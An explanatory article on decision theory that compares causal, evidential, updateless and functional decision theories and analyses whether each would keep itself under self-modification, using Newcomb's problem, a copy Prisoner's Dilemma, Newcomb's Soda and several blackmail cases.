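# The stability of decision theories under self-modification

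## Which decision theories are compared, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. The agent has a set of available acts, a number for how much it wants each possible outcome (the outcome's utility), and probabilities that express its beliefs. Most theorists agree that it should multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the products, and take the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probability to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would bring about the outcome, while evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent has performed the act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds that decades of debate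 have produced no consensus between them.

The two theories recommend the same act in everyday choices, because an act causes most of what correlates with it. They differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, or when a very similar agent faces the same choice elsewhere.

An agent that can change how it makes decisions has only its present decision theory to judge which theory it should use from now on. A CDT agent will sometimes conclude that it should stop using CDT. Researchers studying stability under self-modification work out when this happens and how the agent would decide afterward, but they disagree about whether the result counts against the theory the agent started with.

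### Two problems that divide the theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left the box empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

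The other standard case is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), two identical deterministic programs play once without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each can cooperate or defect, and each tries to maximize only its own payoff, which is listed first in every pair below.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
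|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two identical deterministic programs in identical positions make the same choice, so only the outcomes (2, 2) and (1, 1) can occur. But neither program's choice causes the other's. Problems in which a choice correlates with something it does not cause are called Newcomblike problems.

### What each theory maximises

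All the theories in this debate fit one template. The value of an act *a* is the sum, over the possible outcomes *o*, of the utility of *o* times the probability of *o* on the supposition that the agent does *a*. They differ in how the agent should do the supposing. Write *x* for whatever the agent has observed so far. Then the two older theories tell the agent to pick the act with the highest value of, respectively,

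CDT: Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)

EDT: Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)

P stands for the agent's own probabilities, a point Sjölander thinks authors too often leave vague. The only difference between the lines is the "do", notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out P(o | do(a), x), the agent starts from a model of what causes what. It sets the act to *a*, cuts every link from the act's normal causes, and recalculates only what lies causally downstream of the act. To work out P(o | a, x), it cuts no links. It treats "I do *a*" as information and revises its beliefs about everything, including what happened yesterday.

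In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full. The prediction has already been made, so the agent uses the same p to evaluate one-boxing and two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she will almost certainly have left the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

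An EDT agent gets different numbers because its estimate of what is in the box moves with the supposed act. Given that it one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So it one-boxes, and usually leaves with the million. (This is EDT in its standard form. Some philosophers have amended the theory so that it recommends two-boxing. The standard form also needs the agent to be at least slightly unsure what it will do, since probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined.)

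CDT and EDT also disagree in the copy dilemma. If p is now the probability that the copy cooperates, a CDT agent computes an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so both programs defect and each gets 1. An EDT agent cooperates because it reasons that if it cooperates, the copy has certainly cooperated too and it gets 2, whereas if it defects, the copy has defected too and it gets 1.

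Soares and Fallenstein regard the CDT answer here as a plain mistake, though they acknowledge that many decision theorists think defection is rational even against a perfect copy. The argument for defection is hard to dismiss. Whatever the other program does, the defector does better than it would have done by cooperating, and this is true even of CDT agents that end up with the smaller prize. The opposing argument is that agents that cooperate with their copies end up with the larger prize. Neither argument depends on perfect prediction. With these payoffs, an EDT agent one-boxes if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and it cooperates with an imperfect copy if the copy matches its choice more than 75% of the time.

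Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes the thing that the agent chooses. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out the idea from the standpoint of a program that knows its own source code. Such a program can ask what would follow, everywhere that anyone runs or predicts this code, if the code gave one output for a certain input and not another. When the input arrives, the program does not first strike out the possibilities that the input rules out. It goes on weighing all the situations in which its answer makes a difference, with the probabilities it started from. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the mathematics. In the second and better-known of Dai's two versions, the agent considers every policy π, meaning every complete rule that assigns an act to each observation it might make, and picks the one with the highest value of

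UDT: Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

where P is the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. There is no *x* in the formula. The agent can do the whole calculation in advance, and afterwards it only looks up what the chosen policy prescribes for the observation it has made.

In both problems above, UDT agrees with EDT: its agent one-boxes, and it cooperates with its copy. The two theories disagree if the opaque box is made transparent as well, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why an EDT agent now takes both boxes. It can see what the prediction was, so its act gives no further evidence about it, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. A UDT agent compares the expected values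 that policies had before it saw the boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A policy of always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000, as before. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full, and taking it when the other box is empty, has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, which is $990,010. The UDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, which strikes many people as bizarre.

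Timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, and functional decision theory (FDT), which he later developed with Soares, keep CDT's method of intervening on a model, but they intervene on the output of the algorithm that produces the agent's act rather than on the act itself. This also changes everything that depends on that output, including the choice of a copy and the guess of a good predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, yet it would be odd to imagine one of them, in good order, giving a different sum while the other stayed as it was. But an algorithm's output is a matter of logic, so imagining a different output means imagining a logical impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to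 do that. TDT selects acts one at a time, while FDT, in the form Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, selects policies, as UDT does. MacDermott and colleagues show that selecting policies, rather than the appeal to logic, leads an FDT agent to one-box when both boxes are transparent. The appeal to logic affects the agent's choice in the copy dilemma instead.

Critics reject the whole approach. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues that taking both of the transparent boxes is rational because the agent is sure to get $1,000 more than it would by taking only one, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. In the critic's view, a rational agent can do worse than an irrational one when someone hands out money for irrational behaviour.

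### Choosing how to choose

In decision theory, self-modification is one more act. A program that can edit its own code can replace the routine that chooses its acts. An agent that builds another to carry on its work makes the same choice indirectly. A person cannot edit her brain, but she can settle a later choice in advance, while she still sees it clearly, by signing a contract with a penalty clause or giving her car keys to a friend before a party. Philosophers call this precommitment. Soares and Fallenstein credit Brian Skyrms with observing in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem.

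An agent chooses its successor's decision rule the way it makes any other choice. It uses its current decision theory to estimate what would happen if it adopted each available rule and acted on it from then on, and it picks the rule with the best expected result. A CDT agent counts only what adopting a rule would cause, while an EDT agent also counts what adopting it would be evidence for. How the successor reasons doesn't matter in itself, so the agent would build one that chose its acts by reading tea leaves if that successor could be relied on to bring about more of what the agent wants.

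So an agent can decide to replace its own decision theory without changing its view of what makes a choice rational. The usual example is a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow and sees that rewriting itself today would affect her prediction. Ordinary causal reasoning is enough to justify the rewrite, so the agent does not need to adopt the evidential view of the boxes.

### Four things "stable" can mean

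Writers on this subject use several neighbouring terms, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from sliding between them.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it is willing, when the time comes, to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a failure of dynamic consistency as a case in which the agent, if it could commit itself early, would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make on the spot.

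In the familiar human example, which involves no predictor, someone values money in inverse proportion to the delay, so $100 in one week is worth as much to her as $200 in two. If both payments come a year later, she much prefers the $200, since 54 weeks is hardly longer than 53. But when the first payment is half a week away, she prefers the $100 to $200 a week later, and takes it. She abandons her plan to wait for the $200 although she has learned nothing new. The cause is the way she discounts delayed payments, and a different pattern of discounting would prevent it.

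CDT produces the same kind of reversal in agents whose values don't change. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small sum. Carrying out the threat would now leave Alice worse off, so if she follows CDT she lets the matter drop. But Bob would not have stolen from someone who carries out her threats, and before the theft Alice would gladly have become such a person if Bob could have seen the change. Her values are the same before and after the theft, but afterward her choice can no longer prevent it.

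An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, calls a decision system reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of similar systems. It is natural to add that the agent should not strictly prefer a successor that decides differently, since approving a second-best option would mean little. Yudkowsky's earlier definition, from 2010, calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had another algorithm. Such a wish can be about the past, but choosing a successor affects only the future. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's boxes may well wish it had always been a one-boxer, because the box would then be full. But the prediction has already been made, so it has no causal reason to become one now. That wish makes it inconsistent by the 2010 definition, whereas by the Alignment Forum's the answer depends on which problems it has yet to face.

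Dynamic consistency and reflective consistency are closely related. An agent that foresees breaking its own best plan has a motive to rewrite itself so that it will follow the plan. LessWrong gives this as a reason to worry about dynamically inconsistent AI systems, because self-modification is risky. But dynamic consistency does not guarantee reflective consistency. If a billionaire paid agents for running a particular algorithm, regardless of what they did with it, even an agent that always kept to its plans would have a reason to switch to it.

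Reflective stability is a stronger condition than reflective consistency. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or edit its own code, it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. The standard example of the difference is a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough option rather than the best one. It either does nothing or accepts a plan whose expected utility exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. The satisficer expects a utility of 12 from building another satisficer with the same threshold, and 40 from building a maximiser, which looks for the best plan available. It would approve either plan because both exceed the threshold, and it has no preference between them. The satisficer is reflectively consistent, since it can accept a successor of its own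 kind and doesn't prefer another, but it is not reflectively stable, because nothing in its way of deciding keeps it from becoming a maximiser.

Yudkowsky's qualification "in the respect under discussion" matters because an agent can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily build only successors that want the same, because any other kind would make fewer. Its goal is therefore reflectively stable. But if it follows CDT and expects to deal with predictors, its decision theory is unstable. It will build a successor that also wants paperclips but chooses by a different rule, because that successor will get more of them. The example also shows that calling a goal stable does not mean it is good, since people who do not share the agent's goal would prefer it to be unstable.

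A decision theory is self-recommending if an agent that follows it, and uses it to decide which theory to follow, finds it among the permissible answers, possibly tied with others. Soares and Fallenstein take the term from Skyrms and from Christopher Meacham, and use "not self-recommending" interchangeably with "unstable under reflection". This test and the test of reflective consistency usually give the same result, but the available options differ slightly. An agent choosing a successor can settle for a small patch that would hardly count as a theory of rational choice, such as an instruction to cooperate with one particular copy.

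Whether a theory has any of these properties depends on the problems its followers expect to meet. The Alignment Forum entry overstates the case against CDT by claiming that a causal decision theorist that can modify itself will approve only something that is not a causal decision theorist. This is true of an agent that expects Newcomblike problems that its rewrite could still influence, but a CDT agent that expected never to be predicted or copied would have no such reason to change.

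### A different property with a similar name

Philosophers also call CDT "unstable" in a sense unrelated to successors. In some problems, its advice changes as the agent makes up its mind, because the act that looks best depends on which act the agent thinks it is about to perform. In the best-known case, Death in Damascus, a man must choose which of two cities to be in tomorrow, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Once he settles on one city, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other.

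Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, gives an example without a predictor. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, but she doesn't know which, and she can stop only one. She knows from her history books that the library burned. So if she stops the general on the left, the orders must have gone to the one on the right, and stopping him would have saved the library. The same holds the other way round. While she expects to stop the right-hand general, CDT recommends stopping the left-hand one, and once she begins to expect to do that, it recommends stopping the right-hand one. The two choices look equally good only when she thinks she is equally likely to make either. Gallow finds this troubling, because permission to do something is of little use if it lapses whenever the agent acts on it.

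This kind of instability occurs within a single decision, while the agent's theory stays fixed, and it can be absent where the reflective kind is present. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent calculates that taking two boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so CDT's recommendation doesn't change. But the day before the prediction, the same agent would arrange to take only one box if given the chance. EDT is stable in Gallow's sense because its verdicts do not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act. This does not settle whether an EDT agent with access to its own code would keep using EDT.

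## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Newcomb's predictor is coming. On Wednesday, the predictor will read the agent's code, decide whether to put the million in the opaque box, and leave. On Friday, the agent will take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time for every kind of agent. The agent can edit its code on any day, and it cares about money, not about which decision theory it follows.

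### What the rewrite is worth

If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes on Friday. The predictor will almost always predict this, so the agent can expect $11,000. If on Monday it adds a line that makes it take only the opaque box, it can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to make the edit. The EDT agent in the previous section had the same expected payoffs, but the CDT agent calculates them by causal reasoning, because what it writes on Monday determines what the predictor reads on Wednesday.

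By Thursday the edit is no longer worth making, because the prediction has been made and the edit costs $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, borrows from Gary Drescher the example of a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise the agent against becoming a one-boxer on Thursday, so the agent doesn't need to ask her.

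On both days, the edit is worth Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where Δ is the amount by which the edit lowers the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Δ is 0.98 on Monday and zero on Thursday. Sjölander reaches the same condition by imagining a policymaker who could make a whole population follow one theory. CDT does better than EDT in Newcomb's problem when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. Even if the predictor is right only 50.1% of the time, Δ is 0.002 and the edit is worth $1,000. With only a 1% chance of a visit from the 99% predictor, the edit is still worth $9,790, provided that the new line does nothing on other occasions.

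In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) grants that one kind of CDT agent would refuse the edit. This agent values causal reasoning for its own sake, so much that no amount of money could compensate for abandoning it. He calls the agent consistent, but only trivially, because an agent that values following a theory above everything else won't revise that theory, whichever theory it is.

A defender of CDT can point out that the ordinary, money-minded agent has the same preferences on Monday and Thursday. Resolving on Monday to take one box costs it $1,000 and makes the million very likely, while resolving on Thursday costs $1,000 and does nothing to make the million more likely. Yudkowsky sets out this reply and rejects it because the timing makes no difference to what anyone receives. An agent that decides on Monday to take one box and an agent that decides on Friday both usually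 find the million, since the predictor foresees them equally well. The defender will answer that only the Monday decision helped put the million there. The two sides agree about how much money each kind of agent gets, but disagree about whether an agent should choose by what its choice causes or by what agents who choose that way receive.

### One program, then two

Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal with a copy instead of a predictor. At t=1 a CDT agent can rewrite itself. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 each program can rewrite itself, and at t=4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

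At t=1 there is only one program, and both players will run whatever code it gives itself. If it leaves its code alone, two CDT agents will meet at t=4, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. It would do better still if it defected while its copy cooperated, but that can't happen when both players have the same code. So it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy.

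Now suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself at t=1. At t=3 there are two programs, and neither can affect the other. By the CDT calculation in the previous section, defecting is better by 1 however likely the other program is to cooperate, so the agent declines the rewrite it would have chosen at t=1. The other program reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

The reasoning at t=3 would be correct for an outsider. Soares and Fallenstein note that an outsider who could reprogram one of the two players after the copying, and who wanted that player to do well, should make it defect, because nobody would be making the matching change to the other player. The CDT agent thinks about its own code as this outsider would, but its decision to edit itself comes from the code that both programs share.

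### A rule with a date in it

An agent that expected many such problems would not want to write a separate patch for each of them. Soares and Fallenstein work out the general rule that it would adopt. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will choose to act, from then on, in whatever way is best according to the causal counterfactuals it draws at t. In other words, it asks what installing each possible policy at that moment would cause, and installs the best one. Writers on the subject call the resulting agent Son-of-CDT. In the notation of the previous section, it follows the policy π with the highest value of

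Son-of-CDT: Σ P_t(o | do(π at t)) × U(o)

where P_t stands for the agent's beliefs at time t, and "do(π at t)" for the physical event of installing the policy then.

This formula looks more like UDT's than CDT's. The agent ranks whole policies and does not rank them again after making new observations. Son-of-CDT can therefore do some of the odd things that a UDT agent does. MacDermott and colleagues consider a CDT agent that will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent would accept a chance to bind itself in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever it sees the million, because at that point this policy has the higher expected value. Its successor would then see both prizes and take only the million.

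Unlike UDT, a CDT agent choosing which policy to install ignores any correlation between the policy and events that have already happened, because installing a policy on Monday can change only what happens after Monday. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor, but two if she examined the original CDT agent and inferred what its successor would do.

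Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday and the predictor may have scanned its code on Sunday. The agent could adopt a rule of always taking one box, or it could add an exception for taking both boxes when the predictor relied on Sunday's scan. If she reads the code on Wednesday instead, the two rules give the same result. If she relies on Sunday's scan, nothing the agent writes on Monday can affect her prediction, so the rule with the exception earns $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent therefore strictly prefers that rule if it gives any probability to her relying on Sunday's scan. A good predictor can deduce from the scan that the agent will include the exception, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

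The agent's choice depends on when the predictor collected her information, not on when she fills the box. If she fills it on Thursday using only a scan from Sunday, the agent will still two-box.

Yudkowsky had expected a more complete change. He describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who always makes the choice that an agent benefits most from being disposed to make. He argues that a CDT agent able to bind itself would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do, even in problems it had not foreseen, and so would fully become Gloria. Soares and Fallenstein later showed that the change would be incomplete. If the unforeseen problem involves a prediction based on Sunday's scan, Gloria takes one box, but on Monday the CDT agent has no causal reason to imitate her.

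According to Arbital, any further agents that Son-of-CDT builds will all treat the same moment as special. This is because Son-of-CDT judges its successors from the standpoint of that Monday, and a successor with a later date would do worse from there. Self-modification therefore stops after one step, at an agent that approves of itself, but which agent that is depends on when the process started. Suppose two CDT agents have identical goals, and the predictor reads both on Wednesday. The first gets access to its code on Monday, so it will take one box on Friday. The second gets access on Thursday, so it will take two. Each then follows the rule that CDT recommended to it, and they will permanently disagree about how to respond to that prediction.

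This also gives a CDT agent a reason to hurry, because its successor will handle badly any prediction made before the rewrite. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov compares the process to a gradual loss of values. As time passes, a CDT agent stops taking account of more and more events because it can no longer causally affect them. Becoming Son-of-CDT prevents further loss but does not restore what the agent has already lost.

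### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the exception for old information can harm an agent even though most predictions that matter to it are still to come, because anyone who keeps a copy of its original code can put the agent into a problem that began before its rewrite. They illustrate this with two blackmail cases that differ only in which code the blackmailer holds and when the agent can act.

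In both cases an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher, known for his honesty and for predicting such systems perfectly when he has their code, has built a computer virus. If it goes off, he and the agent will each lose at least $150 million. After he deploys it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is very risk-averse, so he will deploy it only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

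In the first case, counterfactual blackmail, the researcher obtains the agent's current code and uses it to predict what the agent would do. A CDT agent that finds the virus already in place pays, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. But a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before he obtained the code would make itself refuse. He would see from the new code that the agent would refuse, and would not deploy the virus, so the agent would lose nothing. Son-of-CDT therefore resists this kind of blackmail.

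In the second case, retro blackmail, the blackmailer already has a copy of the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. He knows about this chance and uses the copy to predict whether the agent will take it. He decides whether to blackmail the agent only after the chance has passed. If the agent is the kind that installs the patch, he can tell, and he does not blackmail it. An agent that started out with CDT declines the patch, and the blackmailer collects $100 million.

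The agent reasons as follows. The researcher's decision depends on what an instance of the agent, started from the original code, would do about the patch. That instance is separate from the agent, and nothing the agent does now can influence it. If the instance installs the patch, the researcher holds back, and it makes no difference what the agent does. If the instance declines, the virus is coming anyway, and it is better to be able to pay. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are these:

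| | Instance installs the patch | Instance declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Agent declines the patch | 0 | 100 |

The bottom row is never worse than the top row and is sometimes better by 50, so the agent declines. But the instance and the agent start from the same code and face the same question, so they give the same answer. Only the top left and bottom right entries can occur, and the agent loses 100 when it could have lost nothing. It makes the same mistake, if it is a mistake, as the two programs at t=3.

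Soares and Fallenstein add in a footnote that such an agent might even pay to avoid the patch. By its own reckoning, the patch does harm only if the instance declines, in which case the loss rises from $100 million to $150 million. An agent that puts the probability of this at r should therefore pay up to r × $50 million to avoid the patch. Depending on how the agent models the situation, r can consistently be 1. An agent that is certain the instance will decline has a reason to decline too, and because the instance reasons in the same way, the certainty is justified. This agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch and consider itself $1 million better off. It would then pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in all. Greater intelligence would not prevent this loss, because the agent has made no error in its calculations.

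Modifying itself early does not help a CDT agent if its original code survives somewhere. Even if the agent modified itself in its first moment of existence, it would regard a prediction made from that code as beyond its influence.

In the agent's defense, it is usually sensible to ignore correlations with facts that are already settled. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an introductory essay, describes a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, the two are equally likely, and for $10 a surgeon will alter a palm so that it gives a good reading. The surgery doesn't change the destiny, so a customer can expect $45 with it and $55 without it. A CDT agent rightly declines. Son-of-CDT treats the stolen code like the customer's destiny, as something settled before the decision and unaffected by it. But the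 researcher's decision depends on how the agent reasons about the patch, whereas a customer's destiny doesn't depend on how the customer reasons about surgery. CDT ignores this difference because the present choice doesn't cause the earlier fact in either case.

A CDT agent could reach the other answer without giving up CDT if it thought it might be the instance in the researcher's simulation, because the simulated agent's choice does cause what happens next. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes up this idea for Newcomb's problem, and raises the possibility that an agent should identify with the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem cares about what the real agent wins, and gives probability s to being the simulation. One-boxing then gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so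 it is the better choice when s exceeds about 0.1%. Retro blackmail requires a higher s. Installing the patch saves the real agent at least $100 million if the decision takes place in the simulation, and costs it at most $50 million otherwise, so any s above one third is sufficient.

This defense of CDT depends on what the agent is willing to believe about where it is and on whether it cares about an agent elsewhere. Carlsmith doubts that such uncertainty can rescue CDT. The copy case supports his doubt, because neither program at t=3 is a simulation that the other's payoff depends on in this way, and each program's utility depends only on its own payoff. A program that didn't know which of the two it was would still calculate a higher expected payoff from not changing.

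### When CDT has no reason to change

In every case so far, somebody responds to how the agent would choose, not only to what it does. Yudkowsky calls a problem "action-determined" if the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what it actually does. He argues, without a formal proof, that a CDT agent facing only such problems would not want a different algorithm. A short proof by backward induction, which works from the agent's last decision back to its first, needs four assumptions.

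- The agent faces a finite number of decisions, remembers everything that it has observed and done, and revises its beliefs by conditional probability.
- Its utility function stays the same and attaches no value to any decision theory as such. Any successor would have the same acts available, and deciding costs nothing.
- A policy affects the world only through the acts it leads to. After a history h, an act a has the same probability of leading to each new observation x, whatever policy produced the act.
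- The agent's own past acts give it no evidence about anything they did not cause. The probabilities it will use after a history h are therefore the ones it uses now when it plans for h.

Let V(h) be the most that any policy can achieve in expectation once the agent has arrived at history h. When no decisions remain, V(h) is just the utility of what has happened. Before that,

V(h) = the maximum over acts a of Σ P(x | h, a) × V(h, a, x)

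where (h, a, x) is the history extended by the act and by what the agent observes next.

The argument works backward from the last decision, where a CDT agent takes the act with the highest expected utility given h. An earlier plan could only have prescribed one of the same acts, and by the third assumption an act has the same results whether the agent planned it or chose it on the spot, so no plan does better than CDT. At the decision before that, each act leads to the possible later histories with the same probabilities under any policy, and from each of those histories a CDT agent will achieve as much as any plan could. By taking the act with the highest expected utility, it therefore achieves V(h) here as well. The same step applies to every earlier decision, back to the first. When the agent considers rewriting itself at the beginning, it finds no policy with a higher expected utility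 than remaining a CDT agent.

The proof shows that CDT is reflectively consistent under these assumptions, but not that it is reflectively stable. A successor could have no decision theory and look up each of its acts in a table. If the table listed the acts that CDT recommends, this successor would have the same expected utility as the CDT agent, so the agent would be indifferent between the successor and itself.

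Sjölander proves a related result for a single decision. He assumes that agents' beliefs are accurate and that a decision theory affects their utility only through the act it selects. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well, on average across a population, as any theory that would have everyone perform the same act. His diagram of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction that bypasses the act, so his second assumption fails there. The third assumption in the proof above fails for the same reason.

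The third assumption still permits a good deal of prediction. Suppose the predictor plays ten rounds and always expects the agent to repeat what it did in the previous round. A CDT agent will take only the opaque box in each of the first nine rounds, because this costs $1,000 and causes the box to contain a million dollars in the next round. In the tenth round it will take both boxes. It would make the same choice for the tenth round if asked before the first, since there is no later round to affect, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out that a CDT agent keeps its promises as long as its record of keeping them will make others trust it later.

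If the predictor instead reads the agent's code before each round, the agent's plan no longer matches its later choice. Before the first round, the agent would now like to take one box in the tenth round too, but when that round comes, an unmodified CDT agent will take both. A bookmaker who understands this kind of mismatch can sometimes design bets that exploit it.

These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for CDT to have no reason to change. If the predictor who reads the code is right less than 50.05% of the time, the policy still influences the prediction, but one-boxing gains the agent too little to make up for the lost $1,000. Yudkowsky warns against taking much comfort from this. Taking one box or two is an all-or-nothing choice, so a weak influence may leave the best answer unchanged. When the agent chooses an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several projects,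 even a slight influence from other people's predictions can make the best policy slightly different from the one CDT will later follow.

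## Would an evidential decision theorist change itself as well?

An EDT agent takes into account the correlations that a CDT agent ignores. It takes one box on Friday anyway, so on Monday it has no reason to bind itself to one box, and it cooperates with its copy without a patch. In other problems, however, an EDT agent would pay to bind itself to a choice that it would later reject, so an EDT agent with access to its own code might not be content to go on using EDT.

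### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky constructed one such problem by reversing Newcomb's. Each subject in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas, without knowing which, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. A pseudo-random procedure gives half the subjects the Chocolate Soda, which produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and half the Vanilla Soda, which produces a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is subconscious, so a subject can learn of it only by seeing what she picks. After the trial, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda gets $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

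An EDT agent at the counter treats its choice of ice cream as evidence about which soda it drank. It therefore chooses chocolate, which it values at 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, over vanilla, which it values at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000.

Now suppose the agent can bind itself to a flavor before the trial assigns the sodas. No soda has affected it yet, so its decision is no evidence about which soda it will get, and its chance of the million is 50% either way. Binding itself to vanilla is worth $501,000, and to chocolate $500,000. An EDT agent that expects to eat chocolate would therefore pay up to $1,000 to commit itself to vanilla. A CDT agent has no use for the commitment, because it will eat vanilla anyway.

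A defender of EDT can reply much as the defender of CDT did in the previous section. Deciding on vanilla is neutral news before the soda and bad news after it, so the agent is evaluating two different things and hasn't reversed itself. Yudkowsky rejects this reply for the same reason he rejected the other one, since someone who eats vanilla gets the same money whether she decided last week or at the counter. He also put both problems to four friends who had never heard of them. All four eventually chose vanilla, and three also took one box. The sample is tiny, but neither CDT nor EDT recommends this pair of choices at the time, while both would recommend committing to it early enough.

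### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with larger amounts, which they call evidential blackmail. An artificial agent has invested in a company and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher, who is known to be honest and can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money, without revealing which case holds.

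An EDT agent that receives the message pays. Given that it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, as the losses (in millions of dollars) show:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses 100 | No message, loses 150 | 100.2 |
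| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses 0 | Gets the message, loses 150 | 0.6 |

The EDT agent can also do this calculation before any message arrives. At that point, its willingness to pay is not evidence about whether there is a scandal, so it would patch itself to refuse, and would pay up to $99.6 million for the patch. Once it has the message, it would pay up to $50 million to avoid the same patch. A CDT agent favors refusing both before and after the message arrives, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

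The EDT agent changes its mind because the message creates a correlation between paying and being free of scandal that did not exist before. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether an agent would pay or refuse. But because the researcher chose whom to write to, all the agents that receive the message and would pay are free of scandal, while all those that would refuse have one. An agent that would pay therefore hands over $100 million only when there is no scandal.

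With these amounts, an EDT agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. If he were right 99% of the time whatever the agent did, an agent that refused would put the chance of a scandal at only about 28%, since scandals are rare and many of his messages to such agents would be mistakes. Refusing would then cost an expected $43 million, and an EDT agent would refuse. With other amounts, the trick can work with much less accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares use a homeowner who may have termites, with $1,000,000 of damage at stake and a demand for $1,000. They call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the chance of termites is also 0.4%, a blackmailer who is right 55% of the time can extract the money.

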